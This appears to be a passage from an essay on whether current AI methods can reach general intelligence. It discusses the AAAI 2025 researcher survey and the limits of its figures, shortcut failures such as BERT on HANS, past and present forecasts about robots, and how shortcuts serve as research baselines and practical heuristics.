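The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for a report by a panel of 24 experts, described in AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The AAAI asked them how likely "scaling up current approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About 60% expected symbolic methods, which reason with explicit statements, to make up at least half of what is needed.

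AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, of whom about a fifth were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% worked in corporate research. They could choose which themes to answer, and AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* shows that only 36%, or about 170 people, answered the questions in that chapter. The 76% may therefore not be a share of all 475. The survey also preceded the models that raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, and "current approaches" can mean different things. Someone who answered "unlikely" may have thought models would need reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, or a completely new design.

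Evidence that shortcuts fail in new conditions can't show which research programme is right. More training examples corrected much of BERT's failure on HANS without any change to the network's design, though a critic could have blamed that failure on the network's lack of explicit grammar. To show that a rival method works better, its supporters have to build it and test it on the same altered cases.

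The history of neural networks shows how risky it is to dismiss a method because its current version fails. Brooks recalls in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* that most researchers gave up on them after a critical book in 1969, and again in the 1990s. Methods for training networks with more layers later revived the field.

Failures are even weaker evidence of how long general AI will take. In the same 2018 essay, Brooks suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. Scientific American reports that in March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said the problem of humanoid robots was only a few years from being solved. Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six after seeing Physical Intelligence's results. He also noted that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until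 2024.

### How shortcuts can help research

Researchers can use shortcuts without expecting them to add up to general intelligence. A system that works well enough for one job can collect data, as Ambi's sorting machines do, and people can handle the cases it gets wrong. Some hand-built methods have also led to successful products, such as the Roomba. Brooks says that two thirds of the world's video games use behaviour trees.

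Shortcuts also make good baselines. A classifier that never saw the premises scored 67% on SNLI, so a score of 70% on that test would have been poor evidence that a system understood how two sentences relate. Designers of a new test can run the simplest known shortcuts on it before anyone uses it to measure intelligence. If a shortcut does well, they can add minimal pairs that it gets wrong.

For some problems, a general algorithm is impossible or may be impractical. Valiant gives the example of compilers, programs that translate code. Compilers use heuristics to analyse code because no method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Computer scientists also believe that no efficient algorithm solves every case of certain scheduling and planning problems. A general AI would face the same limits, so it would need heuristics for such problems whichever research approach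 produced it.
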